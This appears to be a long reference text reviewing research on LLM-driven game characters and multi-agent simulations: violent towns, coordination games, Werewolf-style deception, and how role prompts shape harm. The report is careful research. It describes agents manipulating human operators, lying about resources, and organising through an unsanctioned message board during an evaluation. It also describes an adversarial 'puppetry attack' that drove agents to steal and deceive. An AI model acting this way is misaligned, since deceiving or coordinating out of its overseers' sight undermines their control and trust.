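| Anchor | Proposed that public research claims must be testable | Hit Blackbox back to "punch the complacency out" | 3 violations, running on Gemini |
| Kade | No crimes in 1,826 actions | Crimes in 3.6% of actions | 3 violations in 4,122 actions, running on Claude |

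In both of the first two towns, Flora acted on the idea that people who contribute nothing should pay. She proposed a law in the Claude town and robbed someone in the Grok town. Anchor's line about complacency comes almost directly from his role instruction, which calls complacency the enemy. The researchers chose these excerpts, so they are only illustrations, but they suggest that the role set the character's aim and the model strongly influenced how the character pursued it.

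The mixed town makes it possible to compare characters who share a model but have different roles. Three ran on Gemini. Violations made up 7.8% of Flora's actions, 3.1% of Mira's and 0.6% of Anchor's. Anchor had the most aggressive instructions of the three, so the characters were not simply carrying out the aggression in their instructions. Flora's instruction to destabilise rivals could motivate a campaign against the town, but neither her role nor Mira's mentions fire, so their roles did not instruct them to commit arson. The closest thing to an instruction was the tool's description, which every character received.

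The roles match the violations better among characters on the other models, though the numbers are tiny. Blackbox committed nine of the ten violations by characters on Grok, and Kade committed all three by characters on Claude. Lovely, the other Claude character, was to act as the town's conscience and committed none. So the roles explain some of the differences within the town, but not the largest one. Mira and Flora's partnership is another possible explanation, since Anchor, on the same model, wasn't part of it. These influences are hard to separate because each role ran on only one model in this town. A second run with the models swapped between the roles would help.

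Other behaviour that the company presents as surprising follows the instructions more closely. Emergence AI reports that Mira began experimenting on the human operators, testing whether her billboard posts could manipulate what they believed. It says nobody explicitly programmed her awareness of the simulation's limits. Targeting the operators was new, but her role was to run experiments on others and spread strategic information, and every prompt included a promise of secrets to uncover in Emergence World "and beyond". Lovely spent 47 actions building a brick monument to the dead, which fits her instruction to preserve the town's history and create shared rituals.

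### How models affected one another

Emergence AI also cites the mixed town to suggest that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from agents on other models. It writes that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, adopted intimidation and theft there.

In the paper, this comes down to one character and three actions. By day 10, Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened her, beginning with "You burned my home twice", and then stole credits from her on two occasions. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions. (The threat shouldn't count as a crime under the paper's definition, which covers only punches, thefts and arson, but the researchers include it.)

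Retaliation explains this at least as well as learned norms do. Characters recharged at home, so the fires threatened Kade's survival as well as Kade's property. A character who had learned that stealing was normal would probably have stolen from someone other than the arsonist. The all-Claude town isn't a clean comparison, because nobody there burned anything. A Claude town with a single arsonist would be a cleaner one. The platform would allow that, since Akkil and colleagues say it can simulate a lone character going rogue.

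They also report influence in the other direction, and this effect is much larger. Crimes made up 4.6% of actions in the Grok town, but violations made up only 0.4% of the actions of Grok characters in the mixed town. The researchers attribute the drop to a law-abiding majority. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority", which is hard to square with two characters committing 91% of the violations.)

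A calmer town could well have this effect. Much of the violence in the Grok town came in chains of retaliation, and a character whose neighbours don't hit him has less to retaliate against. But Grok also played fewer roles in the mixed town. It played only the scientist, the engineer and the intelligence specialist there, while the figure for the Grok town covers all ten roles, including Anchor and Kade. Comparing only those three characters in both towns would show how much of the drop remains, and the logs contain the data to do this.

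### One published run per town

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times", without giving a number, and published one run of each that they consider representative. They say the specific numbers varied between runs while the overall behaviour stayed consistent. If so, the contrast between a peaceful Claude town and a violent Gemini town is probably not a fluke. The same assurance is worth much less for Mira and Flora, because a romance followed by arson and a vote could have happened in one run and no other. (Testing with few runs is a statistical problem of its own.)

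It's also unclear what counted as consistent. The researchers used their own judgement to give each town a label such as "collapse", and they didn't always follow their written criteria. Everyone in the GPT-5-mini town died, but they labelled it "dysfunction without governance", a category that requires an intact population. By their criteria, a town collapses if it loses more than half its characters, which would cover both this town and the mixed one. Two runs could therefore receive the same label even if they differed in important ways.

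The choice of models makes it harder still to draw conclusions about the companies behind them. The paper describes the four as matched by cost and mentions "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions, but Claude Sonnet is in the middle of Anthropic's range, above the smaller Haiku line. The Grok model was a non-reasoning version, which answers without first working through the problem in text. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from being compared with smaller or faster models. Akkil and colleagues accept that flagship models might behave differently and say that the study was not designed to rank models.

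Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in one of its conclusions. In its post, the company says that the results are not causal claims about the models, but argues that neural methods alone cannot reliably constrain agents and that "formally verified safety architectures" must become a foundation of autonomous AI. Its list of press articles, *Emergence coverage*, includes reports from September and October 2026 on its "neuroformal" AI for chipmakers and its results in formal reasoning and verified code. None of the towns ran with a formally verified safeguard, so the experiment doesn't test the company's recommendation. Satya Nitta, who co-founded the company and co-wrote the paper, was more cautious in remarks that Avaz reports. He said that the results don't directly forecast the real world, but do indicate how AI behaviour can get out of control under long pressure and weak external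 limits.

Other researchers can check some of this, since the paper comes with prompts, configurations and logs. The licence in the company's repository permits non-commercial research but forbids using the data to evaluate models for commercial purposes. This may deter the model developers who have the most reason to check.

The company's second season addresses the complaint about small models. The repository lists Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4, again with a mixed town. The season was under way by July 2026, according to JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), an interview with the co-founder. Emergence AI's press list includes two headlines under this season, both from 15 September 2026. Bloomberg's is about agents that lied and stole, and Science's is about agents that invented their own language. If the headlines describe the new towns, agents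 still stole when run by stronger models, but the headlines don't include counts or the names of the models responsible.

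## Controlled experiments on coordination

Emergence AI published one run per town and had no human towns to compare them with. A controlled experiment repeats a small task many times, changes one thing at a time, and compares the outcome with a baseline, such as human groups' scores on the same task. The tasks are much simpler than running a town, but the experiments show whether a group coordinated better or worse than people would have, and sometimes which line of the prompt made the difference.

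### Guesses that must add up

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) tests groups of 2 to 17 model players on a number game that people had played in earlier research. In each round, every player picks a whole number from 0 to 50. The group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target within 15 rounds. Players can't talk or see one another's guesses. In half the games they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low, and in the other half they also learn by how much.

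Suppose three players face the target 60, all open with 25, and each then tries to correct the error they hear about.

| Round | Each player's guess | Sum | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 75 | Too high by 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | Too low by 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | Too high by 60 |

Each player adjusts their own guess by the group's full error, so the error doubles each round. The group would have won in round 2 if each player had subtracted 5, or if one had subtracted 15 while the other two stayed at 25. With a target of 61, three players who always guess the same number could never win, because their sum is always a multiple of three. At least one player has to guess differently from the others, and the players have no way to arrange this.

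The table gives the percentage of games that each kind of group solved. The models' figures come from a prompt that told them to think step by step, which often helped.

| Players | Small (2–3), exact error | Small, direction only | Medium (4–7), exact error | Medium, direction only | Large (10–17), exact error | Large, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 86 | 64 | 48 | 50 | 35 |
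| DeepSeek-V3 | 98 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 30 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 100 | 95 | 72 | 56 | 45 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77 | 89 | 12 | 56 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 | 48 | 95 | 4 | 76 | 5 | 15 |

Maini and colleagues conclude that the models generally did worse than people, but the results varied by model. In small and medium groups, both DeepSeek models solved at least as many games as people did. Gemini and Llama did much worse than people in large groups and whenever they learned the exact error. All of these models except DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus date from late 2024, so current models may score differently.

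People solved more games at every group size when they knew the exact size of the error, but Llama's small groups fell from solving 95% of games to 48%. The worked example suggests why. A player told "too high by 15" may subtract 15, while one told only "too high" will probably try the midpoint of the remaining range, and those steps shrink as the game goes on. For each point of error, human groups moved their sum back by an average of 0.77 points and model groups by 1.39, which fits this explanation.

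Some people also made coordination easier by keeping the same guess for the whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. In games with exact feedback, 4% of people in small groups and 19% in large groups did this. No model player did, and most kept changing their guesses when the sum was nearly right. These models had a bias toward action even though their prompt, unlike those in Emergence World, did not instruct them to have one.

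Maini and colleagues tried to correct this by telling players to settle into a consistent role and to react less if the others seemed to be overreacting. The average number of rounds went up in five of six comparisons. However, they tried this only in groups of two or three, where separate roles matter least, and the new prompt also supplied the group's previous sum. The result is therefore weak evidence of how such an instruction would affect a group of ten. Mixing different models in one group made the players' behaviour more varied but didn't help either.

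Training had a clearer effect. The researchers rewarded a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, for repeating its last guess when it gave a coherent reason. Versions that repeated their guess some of the time often solved more games than versions that almost always switched or almost always repeated. This supports the view that constant switching causes part of the problem, though the training also rewarded sound reasoning about the group, which may have helped.

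A group of models can also match the overall behavior of a human group even when its members don't behave like individual people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), language models played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The model the researchers selected from nine candidates reproduced the overall human pattern, with cooperation falling early and then levelling off. But its players differed from one another less than people do, and their cooperation depended on the circumstances in a different way. Similarly, a simulated town could have a realistic crime rate even if none of its criminals behaved realistically.

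The number game bans communication, which may make it unfair to game characters, since most of them can talk to each other. But talking doesn't always help. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), honest agents arranged meetings by direct message. With one model, a student and a professor exchanged over a hundred messages per run because they kept acknowledging each other after booking the meeting. In a game this would be a reply chain, a sequence of characters answering one another after a single event. Another model failed every run in which the professor had to bring together more than one teaching assistant. Sometimes its agents never agreed on a time, and sometimes each assistant got a different one.

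A human partner can make up for some of these weaknesses. In *Collaborative Quest Completion with LLM-driven Non-Player Characters in Minecraft*, Rao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people a quest to play with two GPT-4 characters. Players warned the characters about monsters that the characters couldn't see. Only seven players finished the quest, and no comparison group played without the characters.

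### Adventurers who agree too much

*Personas in Groups* compares models with people in something closer to ordinary play, the game Dungeons and Dragons, in which players speak and act for characters in a shared story. The researchers measured 985 human games to establish a baseline. They then had models play seven simulated games, each with the same characters, opening scenario and turn order as a particular human game. The simulated games had five to seven players and lasted 69 to 502 turns.

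The models' games scored lower than the human ones on creativity and higher on cohesion. Simple persona prompts didn't make the scores match those of the human games. This fits what Park and colleagues saw in Smallville, where Isabella accepted almost any suggestion for her party. Characters who rarely disagree are easy to coordinate, but players may find them dull.

The study covered only seven games, and the researchers call the results preliminary. They also calculated both scores from the text alone. If the same model writes every character, the characters may sound alike even when they disagree, and that similarity could be scored as cohesion.

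The lower creativity may not extend to other tasks. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) found the opposite ranking, and it found that both kinds of team were more creative when the conversation strayed from its theme. If the same is true of role-play, the Dungeons and Dragons groups may have been less creative partly because they were so cohesive.

### Personas and thinking about others

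Personas had an effect in the number game. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play it without knowing the size of their group, and with only "too high" or "too low" as feedback. He tested three prompts, each with 200 groups. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second prompt added a persona, such as Andrej, a Serbian quantum computing engineer who is fond of classical music. The third added both a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

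A success rate alone doesn't show whether agents coordinated, since a group can win by luck. Riedl therefore measured the information that the agents' guesses give together but not separately. Suppose Marta's inn has a good evening when exactly one of Marta and Hale is behind the bar, and a bad one otherwise, and each is there half the time, independently. Knowing where only one of them is tells you nothing about how the evening will go, but knowing where both are tells you exactly. This is called synergy in information theory. If the two always came and went together, knowing where one was would tell you as much as knowing where both were, which is called redundancy.

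Riedl scored pairs of agents by how much their current guesses together predict about their next guesses, beyond what either predicts alone. He scored groups of three by how well their current guesses predict the whole group's next error. Short games contain chance patterns, so he recalculated the scores with the rounds in shuffled order and counted only the excess over the shuffled scores.

The prompts ranked differently on the two scores. Synergy between pairs appeared under all three prompts, but least often with the instruction to think about others. Of the groups given that instruction, 18% passed the test individually, compared with 37% for the plain prompt and 44% for personas alone. On the score for three agents, only the groups with that instruction were clearly above zero. Their agents also differed most from one another, with some consistently guessing higher than the rest.

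Riedl concludes that a prompt can turn a collection of agents into a coordinated group. But the more organised groups did not win significantly more often. Synergy, where agents complemented one another, predicted success only when combined with redundancy, where they responded to the same goal.

The prompt also asked for much of what Riedl measured. It told agents to consider what roles the others might be playing, "e.g., guessing higher or lower", and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group. The agents followed this well enough for the measure to detect it, which is an achievement because they couldn't see each other. But complementary roles would have been stronger evidence of emergence if they had appeared under the plain prompt.

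Riedl also ran 100 groups per prompt with each of four other models. The percentages that solved the game were:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Every model here won more often with personas. The smallest gains could be chance, but Qwen3's 20-point gain probably isn't. Adding thinking about others then lowered the win rate for three of the four models. In the GPT-4.1 groups, neither the choice of personas nor how varied they were made a significant difference. Details such as Andrej's taste in music therefore probably didn't matter, and personas may have helped simply by giving each agent something to set it apart.

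Thinking about others can go wrong, as it did for Qwen3 agents, which reasoned in circles about whether the other guesses had changed and sometimes never settled on a number. Riedl reduced the problem by adding an instruction to repeat the last guess if an agent had re-evaluated more than once. Some of the human players showed the same restraint without being told to.

### Knowing who is on the team

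Agents in the number game know that they share a goal but learn almost nothing about their partners. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) varied this knowledge in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. They simulated an information operation, a campaign to manipulate opinion on social media. Ten operatives promoted a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary users, half of whom leaned towards the campaign's view.

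Orlando and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment, each three times for 50 steps. In the first version, the operatives knew only their goal. In the second, their prompts also named their teammates. In the third, the operatives held a private discussion every five steps, where each made three recommendations and another agent combined them into a ranked strategy.

| Average over three runs | Goal only | Teammates named | Shared strategy |
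|---|---|---|---|
| Operatives' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operatives' comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Similarity of what operatives re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |

Just naming the teammates produced nearly all of the extra mutual support. Discussion added more to how similar operatives' re-shares were and how far the hashtag spread. The campaign didn't reach a more diverse audience in any version, although ordinary users re-shared its posts more often.

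The 82% in the first version is far above the 18% or so expected if operatives had picked other users at random. But only the operatives knew the hashtag at the start, so any post that used it was probably worth re-sharing for someone with the same goal, and by re-sharing such posts they could support their team without knowing that they had one.

The operatives re-shared one another's posts without being told to. Their instructions gave them a goal and, in two versions, a list of allies. One operative said it re-shared a post to support a teammate's message and show solidarity. This suggests that game designers may be able to make a faction act together just by naming each character's allies in the prompt.

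Orlando and colleagues ran each version only three times, and they don't claim statistical significance for the network figures. They do claim it for the similarity scores, but those tests compare many pairs of agents or posts from the same few runs, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Another useful test would be to name ordinary users as an operative's teammates. If the operative then supported people who opposed the campaign, the label alone would explain its support.

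### Roles that require lying

In hidden-role games, some players know who their allies are and the others have to find out. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, and the villagers try to identify them and vote them out. In Avalon, one of the two sides secretly tries to make the group's missions fail. In Among Us, impostors aboard a spaceship pretend to be crew members while killing the real ones.

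These roles require players to lie, so a model that plays a wolf and denies it is following instructions. That does not explain why Claude characters in Emergence World falsely said they had no credits, or why characters lie uninstructed in a game about sustaining a shared resource. Good lying in Werewolf shows that a model can deceive when its role requires it, but not how often it would deceive otherwise.

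In *Lies We Can See* (2026), Milkowski and Weninger found that models playing Among Us mostly equivocate and seldom lie outright. An impostor might answer a question about the engine room with "We should ask who was near the engine", which is evasive but not false. Emergence AI's check against the town's records would miss most equivocation, which contains no false statement to catch.

Most older test games use only text. *Lies We Can See* moves Among Us into a three-dimensional world, where characters can also deceive through their actions. For example, an impostor can stand at a machine and pretend to repair it. This is closer to a released game, where the harness records actions as well as speech, and a guard might notice that the machine is still broken.

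Coordination is harder for the villagers than for the wolves because the villagers must work out who their allies are. The wolves already know, as did the operatives in Orlando and colleagues' study whose teammates were named. In an early study, *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2024) observed both collaboration and confrontation among ChatGPT players in Avalon. The rules had already divided the players into opposing sides, so some of each was to be expected. The study also used models now several generations old.

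Newer tests are designed to separate good reasoning from a lucky result. *Beyond Survival* (2025) judges models against strategies that people use, since a villager can survive to the end without working anything out. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a jester, who in the usual versions of the game wins by getting voted out. A player who acts suspiciously may therefore be a wolf or a jester trying to look like one, so villagers have to work out what a player wants them to believe as well as whether the player is lying.

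*WOLF* (2025), another Werewolf test, fixes the players, the mix of roles and the length of the debate so that others can repeat it. The paper warns that results obtained under these controls may not fully carry over to other settings. In a released game, for example, a human player can leave halfway through the debate or accuse a character who isn't part of it, such as a shopkeeper.

### What comes from the model

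The choice of model affects coordination even when the prompt stays the same. In medium groups with exact feedback, the same step-by-step prompt produced an 80% success rate with DeepSeek-V3 and 4% with Llama 3.3. The excessive switching and the endless acknowledgements between the student and the professor also came from the models, since neither task required them. So did some useful behaviour, including the operatives' habit of supporting a teammate's message.

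Changing the prompt while keeping the model fixed shows the instruction's effect. Riedl's agents took on more distinct roles when the prompt told them to complement one another, and the operatives favoured their teammates more once they knew who those teammates were. In hidden-role games, the instruction determines whom a character should deceive, while the model seems to influence whether the character lies outright or equivocates.

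The instructions changed how groups behaved more than they improved results. Riedl's GPT-4.1 groups became more organised but did not win significantly more games, and Maini and colleagues' advice about roles mostly slowed their players down. A designer who tells three guards to coordinate should therefore check whether they catch more thieves, because guards who divide up the inn and talk about teamwork may still let a thief escape.

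In all of these experiments, the researchers decided how the agents could communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a case outside games, investigated by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had organised through an unsanctioned message board during a real evaluation in July 2026.

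## Experiments that vary the role instruction

Riedl changed a few lines of a prompt and measured how his groups coordinated. The same method can show which lines make a character violent, dishonest or strange. Suppose Marta stabs the thief, and her designer suspects the line about wanting every bill paid. The designer could run the theft a few hundred times with that line and a few hundred times without it, keeping the model and the inn the same. If Marta stabbed the thief much more often with the line included, the line would be a cause.

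The repetition is necessary because a single run before and after an edit proves very little. Mian and colleagues point out that small changes in context can alter a model's output even at temperature zero, the setting at which it always picks its most probable next word. An edit can therefore change a scene regardless of what the edit says. A careful designer would also try an irrelevant change, such as renaming the Grey Heron the White Heron, to see how much the stabbings vary.

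Most of the studies below don't meet this standard because they change several lines of the role instruction at once, or change the model or the game world along with it.

### Five faults

The cases fall into five groups according to what is wrong with the text. This classification is original to this reference.

| Fault | Example in Marta's instruction | What might happen |
|---|---|---|
| A situation left uncovered | Nothing about theft | She stabs the thief, or offers him an ale |
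| A trait without limits | "You are proud of your ale" | She praises the ale while the kitchen burns |
| A goal without limits | "You want every bill paid" | She locks Oswin in his room until he pays |
| Conflicting orders | "You want a quiet house and every bill paid" | Oswin loudly refuses to pay, and she can't have both |
| A harmful role without a boundary | "You secretly poison your guests" | She poisons the player in the first scene |

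The groups overlap. A goal without limits also leaves out what the character mustn't do to reach it, and one line can have two faults, as the line about bills does. Separating the groups is still useful because they need different repairs. A designer can fix conflicting orders by ranking them, but ranking doesn't help when the instruction leaves out a situation.

Finding a fault in a role instruction doesn't establish that the fault caused the character's behaviour. In Emergence World, Flora was given the harmful role of destabilising rivals, with no limits, but the Flora in the Claude town responded harmlessly by proposing a tax. A model can also misbehave under a careful instruction.

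### Situations the instruction leaves out

The published case closest to Marta's knife is the unintended violence that Mian and colleagues cite from *Toward Dynamic NPC Interactions* (2025). In that paper, Stojanov, Kouzelis and Spantidi put GPT-driven characters into 3D environments and reported that short personality prompts "can't cover all scenarios". Mian and colleagues present this as a quality assurance problem because a studio can't review dialogue that doesn't exist until someone plays the scene.

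Their summary includes no count of violent scenes and no comparison with longer prompts, so it is weak evidence that short prompts caused the violence. The available actions could also have contributed. If a character can only talk, walk or attack, the model has few ways to make it react strongly.

*Towards LLM-Agents That Play Dungeons & Dragons Using Iterative Prompting* (Joshi, Ajmeri and O'Hara, 2025) examines the gaps in much more detail. The researchers wanted characters that could stand in for players who miss a session. In their game, three characters meet in a brewery, and its owner asks them to get rid of the rats in the basement. A separate copy of the role-play setup acts as game master, describing the world and deciding what happens. Everything ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the particular mistakes are mainly of historical interest. The researchers read the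 transcript of a run, edited the prompts, and ran the game again.

| Text given to the characters | What they then did |
|---|---|
| A few sentences about the brewery, with a different personal goal for each character | Two sat at food stalls in another city while the third went down to the cellar |
| A shared goal instead of personal ones | They were still in different places |
| No city name, and important words in capitals | One came back from a beach, one was on a boat and one sat in a café; one took out a laptop |
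| Details of the job, and a statement that the characters were strangers | One was on a ship sailing away from Somalia |
| Information divided between characters and game master, with the setting described as medieval fantasy | They introduced themselves and planned before going downstairs, but in one run a brewmaster and an innkeeper whom no prompt had mentioned argued in circles |

The researchers then closed the brewery to other customers and specified that its owner was the only NPC.

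The laptop belonged to a character who was reviewing notes on a project proposal and found another adventurer missing from her contacts. Conflicting text, as well as gaps, could have caused some of this confusion. The harness gave the characters generated childhood memories, and in the published example one character grew up on "cityships" with zero-gravity playgrounds. A model that receives this memory alongside a craft brewery might not be able to tell which century the game is set in. Joshi and colleagues attribute the Somalia mistake to their own earlier edit, which had removed the city's name to prevent a different made-up detail.

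This sequence suggests that a shared goal wasn't enough to bring the characters together when the prompt didn't specify their location. But the researchers edited the prompt after every run, so there are very few examples of each wording. With more runs, a character might have sailed away from Somalia under the previous wording too.

They ran the finished text ten times, then used its structure for a second adventure about a missing otter. The table gives Player One's scores, which are available for every stage. Each score is the average number of actions per run, using only the middle half of the runs so that unusual runs don't distort it.

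| Player One's actions | Single prompt | While dividing up the text | Finished text, ten runs | New adventure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted the story | 3.1 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Disrupted the story | 2.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Advanced the task | 2.4 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Did not advance the task | 3.0 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that rewriting the prompts improved all three things they measured: staying in the story, working together and making progress. But in the ten repeated runs, Player One took more actions of every kind than under the original prompt, including disruptive actions and actions that didn't advance the task. The share of its classified actions that fitted the story rose from roughly 58% under the single prompt to about 70% under the finished text, much less than a doubling.

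Player Three improved far more than Player One. Its score for fitting the story rose from 0.25 to 7.4 while the researchers were revising the text, and its disruptive actions fell from 2.75 to 0.4 in the repeated runs. The researchers suggest that its original personal goal concerned people or enemies who weren't in the adventure. That would be a conflict between the role and the game, which fits the difference between the two characters well, since Player One's original goal was vague.

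The model stayed the same throughout, but the game master's instructions changed along with the characters'. The new instructions included that the characters would get to know one another before investigating the basement and that the session should end before any combat. Some of the improvement in cooperation may have come from the game master's instructions to describe cooperation. The researchers could separate the two causes by giving the new character text to the old game master, and the old character text to the new one. They also labelled the transcripts themselves, and they recommend agreeing on a better labelling scheme with experienced players.

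### Traits that take over a character

The Australian suspect in Korkiakoski and colleagues' interrogation game is the simplest example of a trait assigned without limits on how strongly to express it. The designers made him Australian mainly to vary the characters, and he used far too much slang. They then switched to a newer model and revised the prompts, so either change could have fixed the problem. Running the original prompt on the newer model would have shown whether the prompt needed revising.

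*NetworkGames* (2025) has a better design for testing traits. Each agent has one of the Myers-Briggs personality types, such as the "Defender", and plays games with other agents on a network. The prompts all end with the same request to make decisions with these traits in mind. If two types behave differently on the same model in the same game, the difference between their descriptions is a likely cause. But each description combines several traits. The Defender is warm, loyal and reliable, values harmony, sometimes cares too much about others and dislikes conflict. A designer who wants a peaceful guard couldn't tell which of those phrases to borrow. Removing "dislike conflict" and leaving the rest would test that phrase.

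Some descriptions also include a weakness, such as being "sometimes overly optimistic". The word "sometimes" hints at how strongly the model should play the trait, while "Australian" gives no such hint.

Players may not notice when a designer tightens an instruction. *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025) compared tightly and loosely constrained prompts in a detective game that ran on GPT-4o, and its ten players reported no reliable difference in their experience. It cites earlier findings that people often don't notice behind-the-scenes improvements unless something visibly fails. With only ten players, a difference would have had to be large to show up. If Marta stabbed somebody in one session out of fifty, and ten players each played one session, the chance that any of them saw it would be about 18%. A playtest of this size can find slang that appears in every sentence, but it will usually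 miss rare violence.

### Villains with no stopping point

Games need villains, but a role instruction is faulty when it describes how bad a character is without saying what the character should leave alone. One profile in *PRISON* (2025), a study of criminal behaviour in language models, describes an ex-convict with an explosive temper and no empathy, who treats murder as entertainment and whose reckless actions constantly make dangerous situations worse. The profile also narrates the end of his story, in which he casually kills someone in a small shop, taunts his partner and dies in the shoot-out that follows.

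Killing a shopkeeper would clearly be instructed harm for a character with this profile. It's less clear how the profile means the ex-convict should act when he meets a child, or a player who surrenders. Another profile in the study describes a man who has brutally attacked a ten-year-old girl and brags about it in a bar. The attack is part of his past, but a model could also treat it as an example of how he should behave next. A designer who wanted a frightening man in a bar might not want him to attack again.

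Violent behavior in roles like these is poor evidence that a model is inclined to violence, because the instructions mostly describe violence. A more useful experiment would keep the same character and change only the limits on his behavior. For example, the ex-convict's role could include an extra sentence saying that he threatens people but never attacks anyone who is unarmed. Comparing whom he attacks with and without that sentence would measure its effect.

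Other evidence comes from giving the same roles to different models. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), which tested how well models play villains, compares two versions of a scene between Maeve, who is manipulative and controlled, and Erawan, who is paranoid and strategic. In the version by Claude Opus 4.1 with its thinking mode on, Maeve snarls and gives away the location of a key for little in return, while Erawan reveals family history and starts shoving and grabbing. This version lost 16 points in the evaluation for that behavior. GLM-4.6, which ranked first in the paper's villain role-play test, wrote a tense battle of wits with calculated smiles.

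The paper concludes that some models reduce villainy to simple aggression. Both models had the same scenario, so the scenario alone can't explain Erawan's shoving. The role was already harmful, but it called for manipulation, and the model used physical force that the instruction hadn't asked for. The researchers picked this scene to illustrate their results, so it doesn't show how often Claude makes that substitution. A designer writing a scheming courtier should still watch for it, because a courtier who shoves people could start a fight with the guards.

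### A robot servant in a famine

*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, May 2025) describes an experiment with both a goal without limits and conflicting orders. In the simulation, which builds on Smallville's architecture, a robot is trapped in an isolated town with its owner, Klaus, and a neighbour, Isabella. Each of the three starts with 15 units of food, and they will get no more until they are rescued.

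A character can eat one unit per meal and needs three a day. At the end of the day, it loses one health point for each missing unit, and it dies if its health reaches zero. In the published example, the robot has three health points, so a single day without eating would kill it.

The robot's prompt describes it as a loyal servant and tells it to help its owner without waiting to be asked. It also contains these lines:

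- "Avoiding death is always your top priority."
- Other people's food can be taken by robbing or stealing, "from the perspective of pure ability rather than from morality".
- The food shortage is a zero-sum game, and people are unlikely to give food away.

The word "always" removes any limit from the goal of survival. It also ranks survival above loyalty, so the text contains a rule for resolving the conflict, though most owners wouldn't choose it. The sentence about robbery brings up the idea of stealing but doesn't tell the robot to steal. If the robot then stole, the theft would fall somewhere between instructed and uninstructed harm, as Marta's stabbing would if her instruction said to protect the inn at any cost.

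A language model checked the logs for wrongdoing such as theft, deception and spying. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Robot's model | Days the robot survived | Food it had left | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 12.3 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 4.33 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 12 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.3 | 10.3 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek models often hoard resources while OpenAI's show restraint, but their figures for leftover food don't support the claim about hoarding. The robots running on GPT-4o and o4-mini left about as much as the one on DeepSeek-V3, and the one on DeepSeek-R1 left the least. All of the robots starved with more than half of their own food uneaten. Similarly, Mira in Emergence World's Grok town died with credits left. So these runs were at least as much a test of whether a model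 keeps its character fed as of how it acts when food is scarce.

DeepSeek-R1 committed more violations than the others, but almost all were mild. Of its 13 violations over three runs, 11 were spying and 2 were deception. The researchers' example of spying is a robot that watches its owner and looks for chances to get extra food. No robot in these runs stole anything or hurt anyone, despite the line about robbery.

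In a second experiment, the harness automatically fed any character about to starve, provided it had food left. The four models tested this way, including DeepSeek-R1, committed no violations. Chen and colleagues describe the rest of the setup as unchanged, so the lines about death and robbery would still have been in the prompt. If so, those lines weren't enough to produce even spying once the characters stopped starving. The comparison is a useful check on explanations based only on the prompt, because it changes the game world but not the wording.

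The researchers then added a "puppetry attack", an adversarial prompt intended to manipulate the robot's decisions. Violations rose from zero to between 181 and 244 per model. GPT-4o, which had behaved best in the first experiment, had the highest total, with 62 cases of deception, 56 of spying and 18 of stealing. No robot killed anyone. The model and the feeding rule were the same with and without the attack, so the added text very probably caused the increase. This result is weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes in role instructions, because somebody wrote the text to break the model's restraint.

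The totals also overstate the number of separate decisions, because the harness gives the robot reminders from the previous day, and these can prompt it to repeat a plan to take food. In the published attack example, one reminder is to "continue discreetly securing extra food" from Klaus, though the next is to consider ethics.

The best-controlled test removes this memory. Chen and colleagues gave the robot no food, its owner 10 units and the neighbour 100, and recorded only the robot's first plan for the day. They ran the test ten times for each model, with and without an added prompt about ethics.

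| Robot's model | Violations in ten plans | With the ethics prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 |

Here the model, the starting situation and the rest of the instruction stay the same, and the change for DeepSeek-R1 is far too large to be chance. Seventeen of its 36 violations were stealing. This is good evidence that adding text can stop a model from planning theft in this situation. The choice of model also matters a lot, since DeepSeek-V3 planned no theft from the same prompt without ethical advice.

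The researchers stopped after the robot made its plan, however, so they couldn't see whether the ethical robot persuaded Isabella to share her 100 units or starved. Adding a remedy also doesn't show what caused the planned theft, which might have come from the unlimited survival goal, the sentence about robbery, or simply having nothing to eat. None of the reported results comes from deleting the survival goal or the robbery sentence. Deleting them one at a time would take twenty more plans per model, and game designers would learn much more about which sentences to avoid.

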